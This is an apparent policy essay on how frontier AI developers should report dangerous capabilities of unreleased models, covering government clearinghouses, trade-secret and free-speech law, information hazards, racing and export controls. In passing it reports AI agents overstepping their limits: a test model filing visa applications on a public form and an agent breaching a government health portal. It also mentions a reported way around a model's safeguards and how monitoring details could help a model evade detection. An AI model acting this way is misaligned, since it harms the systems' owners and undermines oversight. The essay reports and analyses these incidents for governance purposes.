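In the paper's first scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA verifies the result, finds it alarming and escalates it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies responsible for particular sectors then work with the developer to find and patch flaws. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

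Mythos Preview tested much of this sequence in practice. Anthropic warned CISA, the agency that the proposal names, before the April launch, but CISA was slow to get the model. The government testers that the proposal asks Congress to fund would have helped, but a coordinator could not have restored CISA's lost staff or ended the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The scenario's one-year grace period also looks too long, since OpenAI previewed a similar model about a month after Anthropic's announcement.

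**A biology report.** In the second scenario, academic researchers test an unreleased AI tool specialised for designing biological molecules and find that it can produce workable designs for viruses. Some designs are so unlike known pathogens that DNA synthesis companies, which screen orders by similarity, would not recognise them. Forecasts in the scenario suggest that many others could build such a tool within 6 to 12 months.

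The researchers report the finding to the company, which must tell the coordinator if the law requires it. If the company does not report it, the researchers can use a whistleblower channel. The coordinator alerts the biological group, and its lead agency confirms the finding in a Defense Department laboratory. The group then asks the developer to limit access to people with a legitimate need, works on screening that does not depend on similarity, and explores using the tool to design vaccines.

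The laboratory step is the riskiest, because another government could mistake the work for a weapons programme. Elsewhere in the paper, O'Brien and colleagues point to the annual declarations that countries make under the Biological Weapons Convention as a way to show peaceful intent, and similar declarations would be sensible here.

In 2026 these researchers would have trouble finding a part of government to receive their report. The executive order's benchmark measures hacking. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, far more than a specialised biology tool is likely to need. CAISI might accept the report, but it could not require the developer to do anything.

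### What the government built instead

Executive Order 14409 did create a clearinghouse, due by 2 July 2026, but gave it a narrower job.

| | 2024 proposal | Clearinghouse under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability | Software flaws |
| Dangers covered | Hacking, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, deception, loss of control | Hacking |
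| Who takes part | Developers, evaluators, researchers and whistleblowers | AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer |
| Legal basis | Preferably an act of Congress with a duty to report | Executive order |
| Who leads | One coordinator, with a lead agency for each danger | The Treasury, consulting the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA |
| What it produces | Warnings to agencies that can defend | Confirmed flaws and patches |

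The 2026 version comes closer to a solution in one respect, because its job includes getting patches to the people who need them. It also coordinates scanning so that companies don't duplicate work on the same code. But a developer whose model has just become very good at hacking has nothing to submit until it has a list of flaws.

The Treasury is an unusual choice of leader. O'Brien and colleagues did not include it among the four places they suggested for a coordinator, although they cite its financial crimes office as an example of a working clearinghouse. The choice makes more sense given how worried Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was about banks, but water utilities and hospitals might reasonably wonder how much priority they would get.

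### Jay Clayton's task force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Clayton, a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has been director of national intelligence since August.

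Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of the group's charter. The task force must review the risks of AI and how government now learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, then recommend improvements that need no new legal powers. Industry remains mainly responsible for managing risk. After 120 days the White House can extend the work or move it to a permanent agency, so the task force could end up choosing who receives future reports.

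According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, and the 120 days run from then. That puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". A White House account said they discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and one of three vice chairs, will build the system developers will use to report.

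The first case came before that meeting. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and the rest in August. The task force responded that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national security obligation. For now, that "obligation" is best read as strong pressure. The task force's statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). On 17 October Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. In mid-November officials were still recommending incentives, such as liability protection.

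The reporting system may also miss dangerous capabilities, the most important thing to report about an unreleased model. Stan describes the system as an early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. A developer whose new model is dangerous but has had no such problems might conclude that it has nothing to report.

The task force also does poorly on independence. Clayton heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, and told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Michael works for the department that moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. Congress would therefore hear of a warning only if the White House passed it on or a committee asked.

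On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group and will also develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Developers may also hesitate to report a break-in by their own agents if they are unsure whether prosecutors will see the report. Protection for good-faith reports would help, and the task force could recommend it by February.

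### Allies and other governments

Hacking tools and unsafe agents also affect countries that have no say over American developers. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Australian officials disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal in June. The US state laws and the bills before Congress name American authorities as recipients, so they would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

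Britain had the best access of any foreign government until the White House intervened. On 24 September Politico reported that the administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the US official as saying that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" and that the developers were American companies. The official also wanted time to secure US systems before allies got the models.

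In its public reply, the British government avoided criticism and said that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone. Earlier that month, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, though it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Mint infers that the company was following the White House request, but it may simply have been limiting the model's release.

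On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the policy, so developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The public learned of both the request and its withdrawal from newspapers citing officials or other sources, so developers have little to rely on if the policy changes again.

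The American argument has some merit, since each extra copy of a model could be stolen and a few weeks' head start could help US agencies patch vulnerabilities. But testing one after the other uses up time that both governments need. If a developer allows 42 days between internal use and release, as with Mythos Preview, and the US review takes 30, Britain has 12 days left, whereas testing at the same time would give each government up to 42. The United States would also lose useful help, since the British institute found several of the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic list in recent system cards.

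The European Union had less access and fewer ways to get it. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the European Commission was in talks with the company about models it had not released in Europe. The Commission had little leverage under the AI Act because it could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August. In June, US export controls barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals its two newest models, so the company might have been unable to share them with European officials even if it had wanted to.

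The United States could promise to warn an ally when a model, released or not, has found flaws in software that the ally's critical services use. This would be easier to keep than a promise of full access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest passing such information to trusted intelligence partners such as the Five Eyes, which include Britain and Australia. No EU country belongs to that group, so the United States would need a separate arrangement with the EU.

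### One recipient or several?

O'Brien and colleagues prefer a single place to report. Anyone who finds a dangerous capability then knows whom to tell, every report can follow the same form, and a developer has only one relationship to maintain. They would still leave other channels open, so a company could call a contact at the health department directly.

Sending reports to only one office also reduces the risk of leaks. If each office has a 2% chance of leaking a given report, the risk is 2% with one recipient and almost 10% with five. Several recipients are harder to capture, however, because a company or a politician would have to persuade all of them to ignore a warning. If each of three offices independently had a 20% chance of burying a report, the chance that all three would bury it would be below 1%.

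But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because CAISI, the NSA, CISA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Director all answer to the same president. One instruction from the White House could silence them all, and the administration has already stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. A recipient outside the executive branch would therefore add much more protection than a sixth federal agency.

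The intelligence committees of Congress are the natural choice. They can hold classified material and issue subpoenas, and they include members of both parties. They can also leak. At an open hearing, Senator Warner described the test of Mythos on classified systems, though the public would probably still not know about it if he had not.

Ideally, a single civilian office would receive every report, and the intelligence committees would get a short version on the same day. The office would send the details only to agencies that could use them for defensive purposes. CAISI is the best candidate because it knows how to test models and has no use for hacking tools, but it would first need a permanent director and the money for those 15 staff. The reports could also leave out a model's architecture, training data and training methods, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. A rival could then learn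 from a leak that a capability exists, which would still be harmful, but not how to build it.

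## Do trade secrets, security or fear of intervention justify withholding?

Developers can have good reasons to keep quiet about an unreleased model even when a competent office is ready to receive the information. Disclosure could expose trade secrets, help attackers, spur competitors, or prompt the government to step in. The weight each reason deserves depends on what the developer would disclose and to whom.

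### Trade secrets

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Training methods easily fit this definition. A rival that learned how Anthropic taught Mythos Preview to find software flaws could copy the method without paying for the failed experiments, and Anthropic could not make the method secret again.

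Trade-secret law mainly protects owners against theft and breach of confidence. It does not let a company refuse a lawful government demand for information, so companies worry about what happens to a report after they file it. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government.

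Courts used to treat business information as confidential if releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for individual shops' food-stamp sales. Information now counts as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. The Court left open whether that promise is essential, so an agency that wants candid reports should put one in writing.

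The exemption would very probably cover a test score for an unreleased model, even if the score had little commercial value. Federal employees who leak trade secrets also risk up to a year in prison. Companies therefore have little reason to fear that competitors will get a confidential federal report through a records request. The same protection would also keep the score from journalists.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) limits what officials may do with the secrets they collect. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides, and it challenged the agency's power to use and disclose the data. The Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets are property, so a government that breaks a promise of confidentiality may owe compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because a law passed that year told applicants what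 the agency could publish.

A reporting law for unreleased models should therefore state from the start what officials may publish. That may not be enough, because Monsanto submitted its data in return for permission to sell pesticides. A developer that has to report internal use gets no such permission, and could argue that it never agreed to an exchange.

The EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and to request only the data they strictly need. California's SB 53 lets developers redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

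The trade secret argument is much weaker for test scores than for training methods. A rival can learn from a score how good a model is but not how to build it, and developers publish scores at launch to attract customers. Before launch, a score can still reveal to a competitor that a new model is coming. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests telling regulators and auditors first which existing models a new one belongs with, and the public after a short delay. Delay works less well for a model the company never plans to release, because there is no launch date to count from.

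### Can a state compel developers to publish?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has turned the trade-secret objection into a constitutional one. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists three arguments: that the law destroys property, forces the company to speak, and is too vague.

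xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* asked a federal court in California to stop the state from enforcing the law during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. He wrote that the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to find that xAI was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already complied with the law, which does not ask for model weights or architecture. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the judge did not declare the law constitutional. He found only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for an emergency order.

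The free-speech argument is the one that could affect other AI laws. When a government makes a company publish something, it regulates the company's speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the outcome of a legal challenge can depend on which standard the judge applies.

| Standard | When courts apply it | What the government must show |
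|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker says | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without undue burden |

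Courts rarely uphold laws under strict scrutiny but usually uphold disclosure laws under the *Zauderer* standard. Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, which falls between the two, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win its free-speech claim.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a divided panel had upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report information about certain medicines. The drug makers' association, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling, objecting that Oregon could publish trade secrets whenever it judged this to be in the public interest.

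On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that companies must still report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy under California's climate disclosure rules, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026). The court blocked a requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, and another to assess climate-related financial risks, which it said called for predictions and value judgements.

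The judges who heard xAI's appeal nine days later seemed sceptical of the company, as Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited the court's drug-pricing and climate rulings. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

The climate ruling has mixed implications for laws on frontier models. SB 53's public summaries of catastrophic risk assessments depend on predictions, like the climate-risk reports that the court blocked. A dated test result, or the day staff got access to a model, looks more like a company's own emissions figures, which the court did not block.

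An unreleased model also has no buyers, so it is harder to call a disclosure about it commercial speech. Bernal thought AB 2013 was connected to commerce partly because its summaries help the public compare models on the market. For an internal model, a state might argue that investors need the facts because the company uses the model to build what it sells. The Ninth Circuit accepted an argument about investors in the emissions case.

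Confidential reporting may not avoid the problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a Ninth Circuit ruling against a California law that made online services report on risks to children. The law required companies to give those reports to the state attorney general on request but kept them from the public. SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk could face the same challenge.

If the judges applied strict scrutiny to AB 2013, their reasoning could also threaten SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that he expects the state to win, but he worries that repeated requests for injunctions could still leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". But these cases are about what a state can force a company to say, so even a complete victory for xAI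 would not give a developer a reason to keep a dangerous capability from officials.

### Security and information hazards

A collection of reports on unreleased models would be worth stealing, since one office might hold every leading developer's test results, safeguards and known weaknesses. Government systems that hold similarly sensitive material have been hacked. In 2024 CISA disclosed that intruders had entered a system containing chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses, although it found no evidence that they had taken any data.

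A developer's own network is already a target, since it holds the model and the same facts as a report. The extra risk from a report depends on what it contains. A thief would gain little from a model's name, its general abilities and the date staff began using it, but a good deal from an explanation of how the company monitors its models.

Even if nobody steals a report, the developer can cause harm by publishing it. An information hazard is the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *Information Hazards* (2011) and distinguished several kinds. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be dangerous. So can a general idea, or a warning that draws attention to public information few people had noticed.

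For hacking capabilities, most of the danger in disclosure comes from specific details. Attackers can use a list of unpatched flaws to choose where to strike, so Anthropic initially published only cryptographic hashes of most of the flaws it had found. Such a list becomes less dangerous as people install patches. The general news that Mythos Preview could find old flaws in well-tested software was less useful to attackers, because they could not use the model. They did learn that the approach worked and was worth copying, but defenders learned that they should start patching, so the news probably helped defenders more.

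Biology is harder because even a general finding can give guidance. If a developer reports that its model now helps people past a particular step in making a pathogen, readers learn which step was stopping others and which kind of tool gets past it. Kolt and colleagues would let rival developers and outside experts see evidence that a model can identify the most hazardous and accessible biological agents. It would be safer to give most recipients only a danger rating for such results, and to give the details only to a few officials who can act on them.

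Safeguards are another sensitive subject. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* distinguishes alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch violations, such as monitoring systems. Describing the training in general terms rarely shows anyone how to defeat it, but details of a monitoring system could help a hostile user, and possibly also a model trying to avoid detection.

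Keeping those details from everyone is risky too. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic could fix them because it had let a trusted outsider look. The sensible response to the security objection is therefore to limit who sees such details and how, for example by letting testers work on the company's premises.

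### Will news of a lead make rivals race?

A developer that announces a large advance may frighten its competitors into spending more and testing less. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* says that news about computing power is especially likely to do this. If one company moved much of its computing power to its own AI research, others might feel they had to do the same.

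A simple mathematical model supports the worry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) found that danger can increase when developers know more about each other's capabilities. In a version with two developers, each has a random ability and chooses how much care to take, both measured from 0 to 1. Care slows a developer down, so the one with the higher ability minus care wins. The probability that the winner's system is safe equals the winner's level of care. In the most hostile case, each developer values only winning safely.

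If neither developer knows either one's ability, both do best by choosing a care level of 0.5, and the winning system is safe half the time. If both know both abilities, the weaker developer gains nothing from care and takes none. The leader can then take only as much care as its lead allows. Abilities are random numbers from 0 to 1, so the lead averages one third, and the winning system is safe only a third of the time.

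This result depends on the size of the lead. A leader that knows it is 0.7 ahead can take enough care to make a safe outcome 70% likely, which is safer than when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. With a lead of 0.1, the probability of safety falls to 10%. Disclosure is therefore most dangerous in a close race, and the present race looks close, since OpenAI previewed a model similar to Mythos Preview about a month after Anthropic's announcement.

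But OpenAI could hardly have built that model in a month, so it was probably racing already. The history of reasoning models is more ambiguous. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model, and DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model two months later. The release of o1 may have convinced DeepSeek that the approach would work, but DeepSeek may already have been far along in developing its model.

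The mathematical model also leaves out agreements to slow down, which are the main argument on the other side. Developers will not slow down together unless each can check that the others are not secretly ahead. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their strongest internal models for the first cross-company assessment of the risks of internal use. An arrangement like this lets a neutral body compare developers without showing any of them a rival's secrets. OpenAI has gone further and published its internal perplexity scores.

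Secrecy does not prevent racing either, because rivals can race in response to rumours. Around 1960, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and argued for building more to catch up. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a few. In November 2026, press reports said, without giving figures, that unreleased models far surpass public ones. Such reports could push AI developers to race in a similar way.

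This objection applies mainly to public notices. Rivals learn nothing from a confidential report unless it leaks, though officials who read it might decide that their country has to move faster.

### The export controls of June 2026

The fourth objection is that officials may use what they learn against the developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to comply. On 26 June the department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026).

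The America First Policy Institute says the partial release covered both Mythos 5 and Fable and let the chosen partners' foreign employees use them. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) says about 100 organisations got Mythos 5 back, while it remained unclear what would happen to Fable. Engadget's account is more likely to be right, because Anthropic's own announcement named only Mythos 5.

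Developers could easily conclude from this episode that they are better off saying nothing. Anthropic had been unusually open about its models' hacking abilities and had let the government test them. The controls still shut down the models that officials knew about, but did not cover the successor that, by some reports, finished training later that month. A company with an equally capable secret model would have kept its customers and its staff's access.

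However, Anthropic's openness did not directly cause the controls. Officials acted after a trusted partner reported a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users abilities close to those of Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, reports that CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Fable was already on sale, so a customer could have found this weakness no matter how little Anthropic had told the government about its internal models.

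Contact with officials also helped to end the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had worked closely with Anthropic for two weeks to analyse and approve Fable 5. In return, Anthropic agreed to notify the government of malicious activity involving its models and to cooperate on security for future releases, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Commerce kept the right to impose licensing again. The episode had seemed to reward secrecy, but it ended with a promise to disclose more, though only from Anthropic.

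Fear of intervention is more reasonable when the intervention is arbitrary. Anthropic called the reported methods of getting around Fable's safeguards "simple" and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. Commerce did not restrict those models, and it never published a standard that would explain the difference. But a developer that fears officials will stop a model for a good reason has no case for withholding, because governments want reports in large part to prevent the dangers that justify stopping a model.

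A hypothetical example shows how fear of intervention can encourage withholding. A developer thinks that reporting a dangerous capability carries a 10% chance of an 18-day shutdown, an expected loss of 1.8 days. It thinks that staying silent carries a 2% chance that officials will find out and impose a 60-day shutdown, an expected loss of 1.2 days, so silence looks better. If a law halved the risk of intervention after an honest report, the expected loss from reporting would fall to 0.9 days, making reporting the better choice.

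Tougher penalties for silence could also encourage developers to report, but only if officials sometimes catch those who stay silent. Limits on the use of reports, like those in the AI Incident Reporting Act, do not depend on catching anyone. These limits should still let officials act on a real danger, because otherwise a company could protect itself from any intervention just by reporting first.

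### Telling different people different things

Most of these objections apply only to some facts and audiences, so a developer can disclose more to some audiences than to others. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends a general public report, with sensitive details going to regulators and trusted evaluators through secure channels. The table applies that approach to unreleased models.

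| Audience | What the developer could tell it | Objection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The general capability and when internal use began, after a short delay if necessary | Rivals may speed up |
| A regulator bound to secrecy | Test results, comparison with public models, incidents, and a summary of internal computing use | Officials may leak the report or overreact |
| Cleared testers | The model itself, details of monitoring, unpatched flaws, and hazardous biological results in their own field | A tester may be careless or dishonest |
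| Nobody, except in a specific investigation | Model weights, source code and full training methods | Little, since the developer keeps these secrets |

Kolt and colleagues propose a more finely layered scheme in which developers could keep some findings from some agencies and report to rivals anonymously. But with only about five leading developers, readers could often guess which company a report described, especially if it mentioned an unusual test.

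Under layered disclosure, developers will be tempted to call embarrassing facts dangerous. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* would, for now, let companies decide which facts to publish and which to share privately. SB 53's redaction rule is better because developers must give a reason for each redaction and keep the original text. An outside auditor could then compare the two versions.

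Layered disclosure does little to reduce a company's fear of intervention. A confidential report keeps bad news from the press, but the regulator who reads it may still decide that the company's practices are inadequate. Only the government can reduce this fear, by committing in advance to published standards for when it will act and limits on how it will use a report.

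## Should the public be told when an internal model crosses a danger threshold?

In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that developers tell the public only that an unreleased model has reached a major new capability, not how they achieved it. Ball was then a policy researcher. Kokotajlo used to work on governance at OpenAI and runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed a few weeks earlier, and offered the proposal as something both sides could support.

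### The 2024 proposal

The duty to give notice would begin when a developer "first observes" the capability, as judged against its own safety plan. The government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, could publish the notice without naming the company. Lawmakers could require such notices, or companies could provide them voluntarily.

Ball and Kokotajlo point out that the leading companies all say they want democratic decisions about AI but rarely publish their most advanced research. Voters who don't know what exists may support bad laws or see no need for good ones. Ball and Kokotajlo also feared that only a company and a few senior officials would know about a system of world-changing ability. Confidential reports would not remove that concern, since they go to those same officials, which makes it the strongest reason to tell the public as well.

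The weak point is the reliance on each company's own plan. The main table of thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not hacking. Unless the version in force that spring was different, Anthropic would have owed no notice about Mythos Preview's hacking.

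Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The changes may be improvements, but a developer that can change its thresholds can also postpone a notice by raising them.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's commitments are mainly about safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards "during development, irrespective of deployment plans" for a model that reaches the Critical level. This is demanding for an unreleased model, but OpenAI could comply without telling anyone that the model existed. When the company announced such a model in August 2026, it cited its belief in transparency, not a duty to publish.

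OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Neither the law nor the code requires public notice when an internal model crosses a threshold.

Anthropic promises more publication, in the form of Risk Reports posted online with some redactions. Each report must cover the safety of the company's models at the time of publication. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the reports still rest largely on the company's own claims. A threshold crossing may also go undisclosed for months, until the next report.

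For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic says it will identify the most worrying routes to harm, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and "share this content with policymakers". It could do this without saying which model prompted the work. Since April 2026, its policy has required regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's own governance.

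The transparency rules Anthropic proposed for legislation in 2025 are also tied to launches. They would require a system card when a company deploys a new model or adds a substantial new capability to an existing one, so they would not cover a model like Model 2.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is more specific about governments. The company aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of its thresholds and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Google DeepMind decides whether the risk is unmitigated, and its stated aim is to inform the authorities, not the public.

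### The Astra notices

OpenAI came close to carrying out the 2024 proposal with GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It had run the tests over the previous few days and drawn its conclusion the night before, so the public learned of the finding within about a day. By contrast, Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced the model.

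According to the notice, OpenAI was responding by pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, monitoring the model's actions during training and testing, and planning tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, discussed the risks of developing such models inside the company.

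On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training. It built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

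Release began two days later, on 3 September, first for some organisations and then, over the following days, for paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. If it had waited until it was certain, the public would have had two days' warning instead of 27. The early warning turned out to be right, though one case is not enough to tell how often a company that "cannot rule out" a danger will later confirm it.

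The August notice did not give the date when staff began using Astra or say who else had access. It promised to work with government agencies but did not say whether any already knew. It also gave no advice to people who run computer systems.

### Anthropic's announcements

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April warned the public about a model most people couldn't use, but it was not early notice, because partners already had the model.

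In September, Anthropic published a different kind of notice in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings behind this estimate, which is a good reason to treat the exact share with caution.

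According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin soon included the 26% in a list of criticisms of Anthropic. He also complained that its compliance framework, a separate document, has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Outsiders could hardly have made the first criticism without Anthropic's figure.

The index does not show how close Anthropic is to its threshold for automated research, because nobody can convert "leads 26% of the work" into either of the threshold's two measures. A model can cross the threshold by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by compressing two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so two years in one would mean an 81-fold gain.

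A developer also can't observe an acceleration on any single date, because detecting one requires comparing progress over time. For automated research, a figure published every month or quarter would be more useful than a one-time alert.

In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Techkoll's article is a brief AI-written summary in Swedish, so it is weak evidence for the details. If the report is right, its readers included investors, because Anthropic was about to list its shares.

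Developers can also publish decisions about models that do not exist yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, puts the delay at six weeks or more. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The public learns about the company's pace and caution from this, but not what its current internal models can do.

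### A warning based on perplexity

These notices all depend on someone testing for the right ability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, describes a warning that a developer could give without knowing what the new ability will be.

Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The developer takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

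L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures this on code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. The middle column below converts each score into the typical probability the model gave the correct token, assuming natural logarithms. The rest of the table comes from OpenAI's figures, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports them.

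| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further new abilities, as yet unknown |

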